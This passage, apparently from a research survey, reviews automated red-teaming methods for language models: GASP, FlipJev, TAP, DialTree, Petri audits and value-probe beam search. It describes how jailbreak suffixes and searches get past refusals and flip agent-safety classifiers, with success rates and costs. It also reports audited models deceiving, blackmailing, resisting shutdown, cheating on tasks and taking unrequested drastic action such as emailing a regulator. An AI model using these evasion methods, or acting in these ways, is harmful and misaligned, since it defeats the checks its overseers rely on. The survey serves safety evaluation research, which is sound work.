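$$\max_{e} \ p_\theta(y \mid x + e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_{\text{nat}}(x + e) \geq \gamma$$

Here $x$ is the request, $e$ is the suffix, and $y$ is the harmful reply. The first probability is the target model's chance of giving that reply. The second, $p_{\text{nat}}$, measures how natural the request and suffix are together, and $\gamma$ is its lowest acceptable value.

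A constraint is stricter in principle than Kov's penalty, because a suffix below the threshold is out, however well it works.

A black-box tester can't calculate either probability. GASP replaces the first with a judge's score of the target's reply. For the second, it relies on a suffix generator, a language model trained on readable examples, whose output is usually fluent. The published search does not compare any candidate with $\gamma$, so the constraint is a goal that individual suffixes may not meet.

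The definition of $p_{\text{nat}}$ is also ambiguous. Basani and Zhang describe it as the probability that the modified prompt "is perceived as part of the natural language distribution". If this means the probability of the text itself, it shrinks with every added token, and a fixed threshold would favour short suffixes. If it means the chance that a reader would take the text for ordinary writing, length matters much less, but estimating it would require asking readers or training a model to imitate their judgments.

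The generator writes a couple of dozen suffixes for each request, and sending all of them to the target would be expensive. GASP uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which to try. This technique fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses it to predict the score of each untried candidate, along with the uncertainty of the prediction. Similar suffixes get similar predictions. One rule for choosing the next candidate is to take the lowest value of

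$$\alpha(z) = \mu(z) - \beta\,\sigma(z)$$

where $z$ is a numerical representation of the suffix, $\mu(z)$ is the predicted score, $\sigma(z)$ is the uncertainty and $\beta$ sets the weight on exploration. Low scores are better for the search here because GASP's judge gives lower numbers to more harmful replies. Suppose suffix A has a predicted score of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and suffix B has 1.0 with 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the values are 0.7 and 0.5, so the search tries B. The uncertainty plays the same role as the bonus for neglected branches in Kov's tree search. Basani and Zhang tested three such rules and got the best results from a related one, called expected improvement.

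The optimiser only picks from suffixes the generator has already written, although Basani and Zhang describe this as a search through a continuous space. It can't improve a suffix or combine two. New text comes from the generator, which trains on the outcomes and learns to favour the kinds of suffix that did best.

When the ablation removed both the optimisation and this further training, the generator was much less effective on the two open models tested. A fairer control would test the same number of randomly chosen suggestions and train on the results. That would separate the benefit of choosing suggestions well from the benefit of learning from the target at all.

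### GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The 2025 revision of *GASP* includes results on seven closed models, with ten attempts per request. All seven are now old, so the figures are of historical interest.

| Target | ASR@10 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 32% |

Newer models were not consistently harder to attack. The attack succeeded more often on Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5. Because Basani and Zhang don't report how often these models complied with the requests without suffixes, we can't tell how much the suffixes increased compliance. On open models, the success rates also depended heavily on the judge.

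The test on GPT-4o took 1,723 requests and cost $2.31. Basani and Zhang argue that the number of queries to the target is the fairest measure of cost for black-box methods, since outsiders pay for each query and have limited access. This measure excludes the computation needed to train the generator, just as a count of Kov's target queries excludes the work on its surrogate.

### How readable GASP's prompts are

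Basani and Zhang first asked a language model, Wizard-Vicuna-7B, to rate 100 prompts from each method for coherence, fluency, clarity and conciseness. GASP's prompts averaged 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, similar to PAIR's and much higher than GCG's. The test shows that GASP avoids obvious gibberish, although a small language model's ratings are weak evidence of how people would judge the prompts.

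They then surveyed 52 people, mostly university students, using 20 prompts, five from each of four methods. The participants did not know which method had produced each prompt. According to the paper, 79.23% of them found GASP's prompts the easiest to read, and 16.15% chose AdvPrompter's.

These percentages can't be shares of 52 people, because 79.23% of 52 is 41.2. They fit 206 and 42 out of 260, the total if 52 people each answered five questions. They are therefore probably shares of answers, so people who gave several similar answers are counted several times.

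The larger problem is that the question was comparative, so GASP's prompts could be easier to read than those of the other three methods and still look odd next to a message from an ordinary user. Two of those three were GCG, which makes no attempt at readability, and AutoDAN, whose prompts are long and cumbersome. The survey did not include PAIR, which matched GASP in the model's ratings, or any prompts written by people.

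Participants also picked the prompts that looked most like attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and they chose GASP's least often. Basani and Zhang write that the survey exposed nobody to harmful or offensive content. If so, the prompts participants saw may have been milder than those in the attack tests.

The judge that guides GASP's search uses 21 questions, including one about the prompt's readability. When Basani and Zhang removed that question and repeated the search, the method succeeded on nine of ten requests, the same as with all 21. Rewarding readability directly may therefore have left the success rate unchanged, but it may also have had no effect on readability, since the generator writes readable text anyway.

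### Models that return decisions

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) targets Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe. A developer gives Jev content to judge and a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a news item is about sport. Jev returns a probability for each answer in about 0.3 seconds and writes no text. Developers use such "typed decision models" to sort content, route requests and check whether the actions of AI agents are safe.

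A failure here is a wrong decision. The attacker controls only the content, as the sender of an email would, and adds a suffix to change a correct "yes" into a "no". Jev normally outputs probabilities, so the tester can use them to guide the search with only black-box access.

Liu and colleagues first tried common ways of hiding instructions in content, including direct orders to give the wrong answer. None of these changed a correct decision in 10,240 paired tests on emails or in 1,620 tests on 11 other datasets. They then ran a search that adapts to Jev's answers. It keeps a pool of the best suffixes found so far, randomly changes their words, and tests the results on Jev. The search doesn't use a language model to write candidates, because that would take longer than running Jev.

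In a small comparison, the team gave three search strategies the same budget of 1,500 queries on three emails. Random changes that ignored Jev's answers never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 0.07. A greedy search, which kept only the best suffix, and the full search, which kept several, both changed the decision on the same email, where the greedy search was slightly faster. On the other two emails, the greedy search reached about 0.25 and the full search 0.48, just short of changing the decision. This suggests that keeping several candidates helps, as expected if greedy search gets stuck at local optima, but three emails are too few to show how much.

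The suffixes can have at most 32 tokens and can't contain words that name the subject of the question. If the question is whether a text is about sport, for example, the suffix can't mention sport, so the correct answer should stay the same. The search draws mostly on a fixed list of ordinary words, but it may also insert random strings. Liu and colleagues did not measure the suffixes' perplexity or ask anyone to read them. Most of the suffixes are short runs of familiar words that don't form a normal sentence, and some contain stray symbols or invisible characters.

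### Ten documents to search, 30 to test

Liu and colleagues ran two kinds of search. The first looks for a suffix for one document and uses up to 2,000 queries, which takes about two minutes and costs about $0.10 for an email. The second looks for a universal suffix that works on a whole dataset. It tries up to 5,000 candidates and scores each one on the same ten documents, so it can use up to 50,000 queries.

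The team then tested each universal suffix on 30 held-out documents (24 for the 20 Newsgroups dataset), because a search can find a suffix that works only on the ten documents it used. Jev had judged all the documents correctly and confidently.

The table shows the share of decisions that each kind of search changed. In the last two datasets, Jev judges records of what an AI agent did. Suffixes there could be up to 64 tokens long, and the universal search tried at most 3,000 candidates.

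| Dataset | Question for Jev | Separate search for each document | One universal suffix, held-out documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | Mentions a machine learning course? | 39% | 47% |
| TREC questions | About a person? | 65% | 57% |
| AG News | About sport? | 30% | 10% |
| DBpedia | About a company? | 5% | 63% |
| Yahoo! Answers | About sport? | 45% | 33% |
| Patent abstracts | About chemistry or metallurgy? | 30% | 67% |
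| arXiv abstracts | About computer science? | 40% | 10% |
| 20 Newsgroups | About space? | 55% | 42% |
| European human rights cases | About torture or degrading treatment? | 15% | 57% |
| Full arXiv papers | About computer science? | 5% | 50% |
| R-Judge | Was the agent's conduct unsafe? | 5% | 3% |
| ATBench | Was the agent's conduct unsafe? | 15% | 30% |

Across the nine datasets between the emails and the agent records, universal suffixes changed 114 of 264 decisions, or 43%. Separate searches changed 58 of 180, or 32%. A neutral note of similar form changed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from merely adding text.

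Surprisingly, a universal suffix can beat one made for a particular document, probably in large part because the universal search can use 25 times as many queries. Most of the successful searches on single documents needed more than 1,000 queries, and the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out. Averaging over ten documents may also give the universal search a steadier signal. The results for single datasets are rough, because with 20 documents each changed decision moves the result by five percentage points.

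Some suffixes also worked on other questions. The one found on full arXiv papers changed only 50% of decisions on that dataset but 90% to 100% on five others. It was an exception, as the average over all 72 pairings of a suffix with another dataset was 18%. All these results come from one version of one model, so they don't show whether the suffixes would transfer to other decision models.

### Why a changed decision needs repeating

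Jev returns slightly different probabilities when it receives the same request twice. For the attacked emails, the standard deviation was 0.03 to 0.04. A decision changes when the probability of the wrong answer passes 0.5, so a suffix that scores just below 0.5 can pass it by chance. A search makes this more likely because it tries thousands of suffixes and picks those with the highest scores.

Suppose a suffix gives the wrong answer an average probability of 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.04 across queries. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability will exceed 0.5 on about 7% of queries. A search that tried 100 such suffixes once each would almost certainly produce at least one false success.

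Liu and colleagues therefore query each apparent success three more times and accept it only if at least two of the new answers are also wrong. In the example, this cuts the chance of any false success among the 100 suffixes to about 8%. For each held-out document, they send ten new queries and count the decision as changed only if most of the answers are wrong.

The checks do not fully remove the problem. Of the 58 separate searches that passed the first check, 50 produced a suffix that still caused the wrong answer in at least six of ten new queries. Counting only these would lower the success rate from 32% to 28%.

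Repetition has the opposite effect in BEAST's test, making an attack more likely to succeed, because one failure in five replies is enough. BEAST's rule tests whether a failure can occur within a few tries, while FlipJev's tests whether it occurs reliably.

### A pattern that isn't an instruction

Jev's decisions changed in response to strings of words that hardly made sense, but not to clear orders to give the wrong answer. To find out why, Liu and colleagues altered the universal suffixes and retested them. In this test, the original suffixes changed 46% of decisions. Shuffling their words reduced this to zero, and deleting or reversing particular words reduced it to at most 4%. The suffixes seem to work as fixed patterns rather than as instructions, since an instruction would usually still work after some rewording.

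When the developer's question warned Jev to treat the content as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it, the suffixes changed 155 of 264 decisions, compared with 122 without the warning. Changed decisions fell from 42 to 7 on four datasets but rose on the other five, where nearly every decision changed. Liu and colleagues found that the warning happened to contain words the pattern depended on, so it completed the pattern where the suffix alone had not. A developer who adds such a warning needs to test it with an adaptive search, since a fixed set of known attacks would have shown no problem either way.

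### Three kinds of naturalness

Low perplexity, readability and relevance to the original request are different properties. A text can have any one of them without the others.

Perplexity does not reliably show whether an edited sentence has kept its meaning. The misspelled sentence from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* has a perplexity above 1,000, although a reader would still understand it as "This film is good". "This film is bad" means the opposite, yet its perplexity is only 237.

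Perplexity can also be high for text that people read easily. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests and ran them through their filter, built from mostly English text. The filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 29% of the German versions and 69% of the Finnish ones. It rejected none of the Chinese versions, but a filter built from mostly English text can hardly measure how readable Chinese text is.

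Even a fluent suffix may change what the user is asking. In one of BEAST's examples, the question is how people can contact the dead, and the reference answer is that they can't. The suffix adds a question about religious practices, and Llama 2 replies with a list of them. That reply reasonably answers the new question, so the example is doubtful evidence that the suffix made the model less accurate. GASP doesn't prevent this either, because its constraint covers how the combined text reads but not whether the text still asks for the same thing.

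The three methods have different evidence for each property.

| Method | Low perplexity | Readable to people | Keeps the original meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 70 of 89 successes on Vicuna-7B passed a filter | Not tested; many examples break down | No rule |
| GASP | Low under several models | Easiest of four methods in a survey | No rule |
| FlipJev | Not measured | Not tested; few suffixes form sentences | Bans words that name the subject |

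FlipJev produces the least readable suffixes of the three methods, but it is the only one with a rule to protect the correct answer. Even with this rule, added words can change whether a film review is positive, so Liu and colleagues left a set of film reviews out of their totals. A universal suffix changed Jev's decision on 13 of 30 held-out reviews, and some of the new decisions may have been right.

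An older study of text classifiers shows how far automatic tests can differ from human judgement. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about film and business reviews that nine programs had altered by replacing words. The programs were supposed to keep the original meaning, and all the altered reviews had fooled a classifier. Participants gave the wrong label to 28% of the altered reviews, compared with 11% of the unaltered ones. Where participants also chose the wrong label, the classifier may have been responding to a real change in meaning.

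Participants also identified 60% of the altered reviews as the work of a computer. Dyrmishi and colleagues further divide naturalness into whether a text arouses suspicion, whether readers can spot the altered words, whether the grammar is correct and whether the meaning is clear. GASP's survey covered only readability and suspicion, and it only compared methods with each other.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that such attacks are impractical where people read the text. This doesn't apply to a model like Jev, which may sort thousands of emails that nobody has read. An unreadable suffix then has to get past only the software, so a test limited to readable text would miss the failure.

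## Search over prompts and conversations

Other methods have a language model rewrite the whole prompt or write the next message in a conversation, instead of adding a suffix to a fixed request. As with GASP, the text is usually fluent without a perplexity term, and the search only has to choose among the model's proposals.

Having a model propose the messages makes the search much smaller. If it proposes two messages at each of 12 turns, there are 4,096 possible message sequences, compared with about $6.6 \times 10^{35}$ possible eight-token suffixes. A few dozen queries can cover a useful part of such a tree. However, the search can only find failures that the proposals lead to. A model writing ordinary messages is unlikely to propose the strings of unrelated words that changed Jev's decisions.

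### A tree of whole prompts

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, introduced an early search of this kind, called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). It needs only black-box access to the target. Besides the target it uses two language models, an attacker that writes prompts and an evaluator that judges prompts and replies. Each cycle has four steps:

1. For every prompt still in the tree, the attacker writes several variations. It can see the earlier attempts on that branch, with the target's replies and their scores.
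2. The evaluator discards any variation that no longer asks for the same thing as the original request.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a success and ends the search.
4. If nothing has succeeded, the search keeps the highest-scoring prompts, up to a fixed number, and deletes the rest.

Suppose the tree holds four prompts and the attacker writes two variations of each. If the evaluator discards three of the eight as off topic, the search sends the other five to the target and keeps the best four.

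TAP is closer to beam search than to MCTS because it ranks prompts by their latest scores and never returns to one it has deleted. The attacker has a record of earlier attempts, but the target receives each prompt as the first message of a new conversation.

The off-topic check preserves the meaning of the request, and BEAST and GASP have no rule that does this. In the paper's example, the request is about cutting down a stop sign, and a variation about repairing a fallen one is off topic. A model would probably answer the variation, but its answer would not be a failure.

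### TAP's query counts

Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 requests from AdvBench. They describe PAIR as a single chain of TAP, without branching or pruning. They ran PAIR as its designers recommend, dividing the budget among many short attempts. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average number of queries to the target.

| Target | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% (11.8) | 94% (14.7) |
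| Llama-2-7B | 4% (66.4) | 0% (60.0) |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% (23.1) | 56% (37.7) |
| GPT-4 | 90% (28.8) | 60% (39.6) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% (22.5) | 44% (47.1) |
| GPT-4o | 94% (16.2) | 78% (40.3) |
| PaLM 2 | 98% (16.2) | 86% (27.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 96% (12.4) | 81% (11.3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% (116.2) | 24% (55.0) |

TAP succeeded more often on all nine target models, which are now old, and used fewer queries on six of them. These advantages overlap because a search stops as soon as it succeeds, so a method that succeeds more often tends to use fewer queries on average.

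The two methods also seem to have had different query limits. PAIR averaged exactly 60 queries on Llama 2, where it never succeeded, which suggests that it stopped at 60. TAP averaged 116 on Claude 3 Opus, so its limit must have been higher than 60. The difference probably matters little for GPT-4o, where TAP averaged 16 queries, but it could explain much of the gap on Claude 3 Opus. The counts also exclude calls to the evaluator, which was GPT-4.

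GCG had a 54% success rate on Llama 2, using about 256,000 queries, compared with 4% for TAP. Llama 2 therefore resisted fluent prompts much better than suffixes found with gradients, so TAP's low success rate is poor evidence that the model was robust in general.

Fluent prompts transferred between models more often than suffixes did. Of 49 TAP prompts that worked on Vicuna-13B, 7 also worked on GPT-4 and 20 on GPT-4o, while none of 50 GCG suffixes worked on either. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest this may be because developers updated their models to resist GCG, or because text without a natural meaning is less likely to transfer.

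### What branching and pruning contributed

The team then removed parts of TAP and repeated the test on GPT-4 Turbo.

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching, 40 attempts per request | 48% | 33.1 |

Without the off-topic check, the search used more than twice as many queries and still succeeded less often. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that off-topic prompts can fill every place in the next cycle, which removes all the prompts that are still relevant.

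The version of TAP without branching writes one variation per cycle. The team ran it 40 times per request and counted a success if any run worked, so it resembles a greedy search with restarts. It did much worse than full TAP, which looks like strong evidence for branching.

But the attempts must have been very short. This version failed on 52% of requests, and if the average of 33.1 queries covers all requests, failures used at most about 64 queries each on average, or 1.6 per attempt. The off-topic check probably ended many attempts early, since discarding the only variation leaves nothing to extend. The result shows that TAP did better than many brief attempts, but not that it would do better than longer attempts with the same total number of queries.

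### Training a tester on trees of dialogue

A tree of conversations can also serve as training data. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, presented DialTree, which treats dialogue as a series of decisions and trains a language model, the tester, to make them. At each turn of a training conversation, the tester writes several alternative messages, the target answers each one, and the conversation splits into a branch for each reply. Training drops branches that drift off topic and rewards a complete path only if a safety classifier flags one of its replies. Because neighbouring branches share a history, training can compare different messages sent at the same point. After training, the tester holds a single conversation of up to five turns, without tree search. Its average success rate on 12 models was 81.5%,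 compared with 37.3% for the next best method, although it had trained against only one small open model. In a smaller experiment on three targets, training on separate conversations instead of trees lowered the average rate by only 9.8 points, to about 66%.

In the same tests, TAP succeeded on 20% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 94% in its original evaluation. Guo and colleagues used different requests and a different judge, so the drop does not measure how much GPT-4o had changed. Unequal conditions also affect comparisons between methods. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that controlling the search budget and the judge substantially changed the ranking of conversational methods.

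### Petri

TAP and DialTree are designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for a wider range of failures, including deceiving users, flattering them, encouraging their delusions and trying to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for models' willingness to sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software.

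Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes an audit that starts with a seed instruction, a researcher's short description of a scenario. In one example, the user is near the start of a manic episode without realising it, and the test is whether the target model supports the user's destructive plans. A language model called the auditor writes the target's standing instructions, invents any tools the scenario needs and sends the first message. After each reply, it writes another message or makes up the result of a tool call, so no real code runs.

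The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point. The auditor keeps a full record of the abandoned branch, but the target has none. In the example, the user wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. This tests whether the target's caution depends on how the plan is worded.

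When the conversation ends, a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each behaviour in a list and cites the messages that support each score. It also scores the audit itself, for example on how realistic the scenario was.

Petri needs only black-box access. Anthropic's pilot ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models through public APIs. Anthropic calls the results very provisional because 111 scenarios cannot cover many unusual cases and the auditors are current AI models with limited abilities. It recommends reading the transcripts as well as the scores.

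Researchers can also change one part of a scenario at a time to find out what caused a failure. In one set of audits, the target worked for a fictional organisation and came across evidence of wrongdoing in its files. Some models tried to report the organisation to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. They did this less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, or when the organisation's leaders were not involved.

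Petri searches depth-first, following one conversation at a time. The auditor writes the messages and decides whether to continue, stop or roll back, so it may spend many turns on a conversation that will not produce a failure, or abandon one that was about to.

### An audit as a chain of decisions

In October 2026 Jao and Lampinen published a method that separates these two tasks. They describe an audit as an MDP. Each action is the auditor's next message, and the reward is a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how strongly the target shows the behaviour under test.

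A search that ranks conversations by their current scores would drop one that is harmless so far but about to go wrong. Ranking them by value avoids this, because the value of a state also includes the scores that are likely to follow:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = r(s) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi,\, a \sim P}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a conversation in terms of the values of the conversations that can follow it. Here $r(s)$ is the judge's score for the conversation $s$, $u$ is the auditor's next message, drawn from $\pi$, and $a$ is the target's reply, drawn from $P$. Adding both to $s$ gives $s'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $u$ and $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

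A second version assumes that the auditor always sends the best possible message:

$$V^{*}(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_{u} \, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P}\left[V^{*}(s')\right]$$

Suppose the three turns of a conversation score 0, 0.1 and 0.8. The last turn has a value of 0.8, so the middle one has a value of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$, and the opening one has a value of $0 + 0.9 \times 0.82 = 0.74$. The target's opening reply was harmless, but its value is high because it led to turns with higher scores. If the middle turn had a second continuation that scored 0.2, the two continuations would average 0.5, and the middle turn's $V^{\pi}$ would be $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. Its $V^{*}$ would stay at 0.82 because $V^{*}$ uses the maximum.

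These values are discounted totals, as in Kov's search, so a conversation with many mild failures can outrank one with a single serious failure. Jao and Lampinen still measure an audit by its highest score.

### Reading the value from the target

Nobody can calculate these values exactly, because that would require trying every continuation. Jao and Lampinen estimate them from the target's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each exchange, they take the activations at one layer of the model and average them over the tokens. A linear probe then multiplies each of the resulting numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

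$$\hat{V} = w^{\top} h$$

where $h$ is the averaged activations, $w$ is the list of weights and $\hat{V}$ is the estimated value. To fit the weights, Jao and Lampinen run audits, have a judge score every exchange and work backwards to get each exchange's value, as in the example above. They then choose the weights whose estimates have the smallest squared error. Each behaviour and each model size needs its own probe, but the target model itself does not change.

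Earlier researchers had used linear probes to detect properties of a model's current state, such as whether it was being deceptive. A value probe instead predicts what a judge will find in later turns. It adds little computation, because the target already computes the activations while writing its reply.

Value probes are not a black-box method. They work on open models or in a developer's own tests, but not on a model that outsiders can reach only through an API.

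### Beam search at equal token cost

The search keeps four conversations open. At each of 12 turns, the auditor writes two possible messages for each conversation, the target answers all eight, and the search keeps four of the extended conversations. This takes $4 \times 2 \times 12 = 96$ replies from the target. The auditor only proposes messages and no longer decides when to roll back.

Jao and Lampinen tested four ways of choosing which conversations to keep. Two used value probes, one for each version of the equation. In the third, Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and forecast how strongly the target would show the behaviour in later turns. The fourth chose at random. They compared all four with ordinary Petri audits of the same scenarios.

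The comparison with Petri counted each audit only up to the point where it had used as many tokens as the corresponding beam search. It matched the auditor's and target's tokens separately and used the later cut-off, which favours Petri. The matching does not include the calls that rank conversations or the audits needed to train the probes.

The targets were Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The tests covered 18 behaviours, including sycophancy, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare, with ten audits for each combination of method, model and behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor in every test and also scored the finished audits. The table shows the average peak score, where an audit's peak score is the highest score that any of its exchanges received.

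| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, probe for $V^{\pi}$ | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, probe for $V^{*}$ | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With the probe for $V^{*}$, the peak score was about 67% higher than Petri's on the smallest model and 40% higher on the other two.

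### What random choice isolates

Beam search with random choice has the same structure as the other beam searches, but it chooses conversations at random instead of ranking them by how promising they are. Comparing it with Petri measures the effect of the structure, and comparing it with the other beam searches measures the effect of the ranking.

Structure alone raised the peak score by 0.24, 0.15 and 0.15 on the three models, from smallest to largest. These are average per-behaviour differences, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.1. Random choice beat Petri on 14 or 15 of the 18 behaviours, depending on the model. Ranking by probes added another 0.06 to 0.10, so roughly two thirds of the total gain came from structure.

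Jao and Lampinen attribute the gain from structure to breadth and to re-scoring neighbouring branches. Breadth is the likelier cause, because re-scoring can't explain the result for random choice, which ignores the scores. If each of four conversations had an independent 20% chance of leading to a serious failure, at least one would do so 59% of the time. The benefit is smaller in a beam search, because its conversations share their openings and so are not independent.

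Most of the improvement therefore came from trying more conversations, and the rest came from predicting which ones would lead to a failure. This is a better test of planning ahead than Moss's comparison of Kov with GCG, which changed the search, the loss and the use of feedback all at once.

The comparison with Petri still changes more than the shape of the search, because Petri's auditor has to decide when to roll back as well as what to write. It may therefore write worse messages than an auditor that only writes. Eight separate conversations of 12 turns each, which also take 96 replies, would be a useful extra control to show whether branching is better than starting again.

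"Random" applies only to the choice of which conversations to keep. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote every message to elicit the target behaviour, so even the random choices were made among good proposals. With a weaker auditor, the ranking might matter more.

### Probes and a judge as guides

The probes and the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked conversations about equally well. On average, each probe's peak score was within 0.05 of the judge's. The judge did better than the probe for $V^{\pi}$ on the smallest model and worse on the largest. There was no clear difference in the other four comparisons.

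The choice between the two equations also made little difference. The probe for $V^{*}$ did 0.04 better on the smallest model, and the two probes were nearly equal on the others. Jao and Lampinen point out that with only two proposals per conversation, the average and the maximum are usually close. Judge noise or the limits of a linear probe could also hide a difference.

The version guided by a judge is the one an outside tester could use, because it reads only the conversation. However, the search asked Claude Opus 4.8 for three forecasts of each candidate and used the median, which adds $3 \times 96 = 288$ calls to every audit.

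Compared with random choice, the ranking calls raised the peak score by about 0.11 on the 4B model, 0.09 on the 12B model and 0.04 on the 27B model, where the confidence interval includes zero. Random choice needs no ranking calls, so a black-box tester could spend the money on more audits. Jao and Lampinen did not test which option finds more failures.

### Training probes on an older model

A probe can only learn from audits that include some failures, and a well-behaved model rarely fails. Jao and Lampinen therefore ran the text of the 4B model's audits through larger models and collected the larger models' activations. They fitted new probes to these activations and the existing audit scores, without using any of the larger models' own replies.

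The transferred probes worked as well as the originals on the 12B and 27B models, with average differences of about 0.01 or less. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, both kinds reached a peak score of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice.

A developer could therefore use examples from an older model to train probes for a new model before auditing it. This differs from using a surrogate because the search still runs on the new model and needs its activations.

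### One model family and a peak score

All the targets were Gemma models with at most 31 billion parameters. Jao and Lampinen have not tested whether probes transfer between model families. They also tried only one discount factor and one way of averaging the activations. The results don't show how much beam search would help on a frontier model whose failures are much rarer.

The judge gives credit when the target moves towards the behaviour, so an audit can score well without a complete failure. A peak score of 0.80 therefore does not mean that 80% of attacks succeeded. The peak also does not measure how often the behaviour occurred or how many turns it took to appear.

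Taking the maximum also makes judge errors matter more. If the judge wrongly gave a high score to 1% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one such error would be 62% in an audit with 96 replies and 26% in an audit with 30. Jao and Lampinen matched the audits by tokens rather than replies, so if the Petri audits contained fewer replies, some of the gain from breadth could come from judge error. The beam searches all have the same number of replies, so comparisons between them avoid this problem.

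The probes also learned from judge scores, so they may steer the search towards conversations that the judge overrates, the same risk as in ASTPrompter's training.

Jao and Lampinen suggest replacing beam search with MCTS in future work. The search could run promising conversations to the end and use the probe to estimate the value of the rest. They expect better search to help most with behaviours that are hard to find with any current method, but they have not tested this.

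### Fluent but unrealistic conversations

A conversation can be fluent in every sentence and still look like a test. An auditor has to invent a company, its files and its software, and small inconsistencies can reveal that these are made up. A target that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism by giving a model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asking it to pick the more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the audit, so 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. Petri's coding audits averaged 4.6%. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8%, without significantly changing how often the target cheated on its tasks.

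Anthropic has also tried to close the gap, adding a classifier to Petri 2.0 that checks the auditor's behaviour for realism at each turn. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts each audit from a recorded coding session, so the auditor doesn't have to invent the opening.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used search to make audits more realistic. At each turn, the auditor writes several candidate messages or tool results. A separate copy of the target model criticises them, the auditor revises them, and another copy picks the one that looks most like real use. The naturalistic constraint is therefore a model's judgement of realism instead of perplexity, and the method needs only black-box access. The search raised the realism win rate from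 10% to 26% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% on GPT-5.5.

The team also used about the same amount of computation to run Petri with more turns and branches. The most concerning branch in these longer audits showed worse behaviour than the realistic audits, but was much less realistic on average. Even the most realistic branch had a win rate of only 18% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for the realistic audits on the same scenarios. This may be partly because the selected branches were three to five times as long as ordinary Petri transcripts.

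Jao and Lampinen's search selects conversations by how badly the target is likely to behave, so it could also reduce realism, which they did not measure. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest using extra branches when the goal is to find as much bad behaviour as possible, and realistic audits when the concern is that a model may behave better because it recognises a test.

Realism also changed the kind of failure the audits found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when an ordinary audit announced the harm, but it went along with harmful steps placed inside routine work, often after its reasoning had identified the problem. Its overall score for concerning behaviour rose. GPT-5.5's score fell, largely because its worst behaviour in ordinary audits had been unrequested drastic action, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had documented evidence of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and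 nobody to turn to. That combination never arose in the realistic audits.

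## What an attack success rate measures

Published attack success rates for the same method on the same model can differ widely. TAP's rate on GPT-4o was 94% in one paper and 20% in another, and BEAST's rate on Vicuna-13B was 82% in one and 32% in another. In both cases, the later researchers used different requests and a different judge.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out when it is reasonable to compare two attack success rates. Its argument concerns rates used to rank models or methods. A tester who only wants to show that a failure is possible doesn't need a rate, because one confirmed example is enough.

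### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate. The survival rate in a drug trial estimates how patients outside the trial would do, and an attack success rate likewise estimates the probability of success on requests outside the test. To define that probability, a tester first specifies a threat model with three parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$$

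- $s$ is the true success criterion, which settles whether a given reply to a given request is a failure;
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of harmful requests that the test requests should represent;
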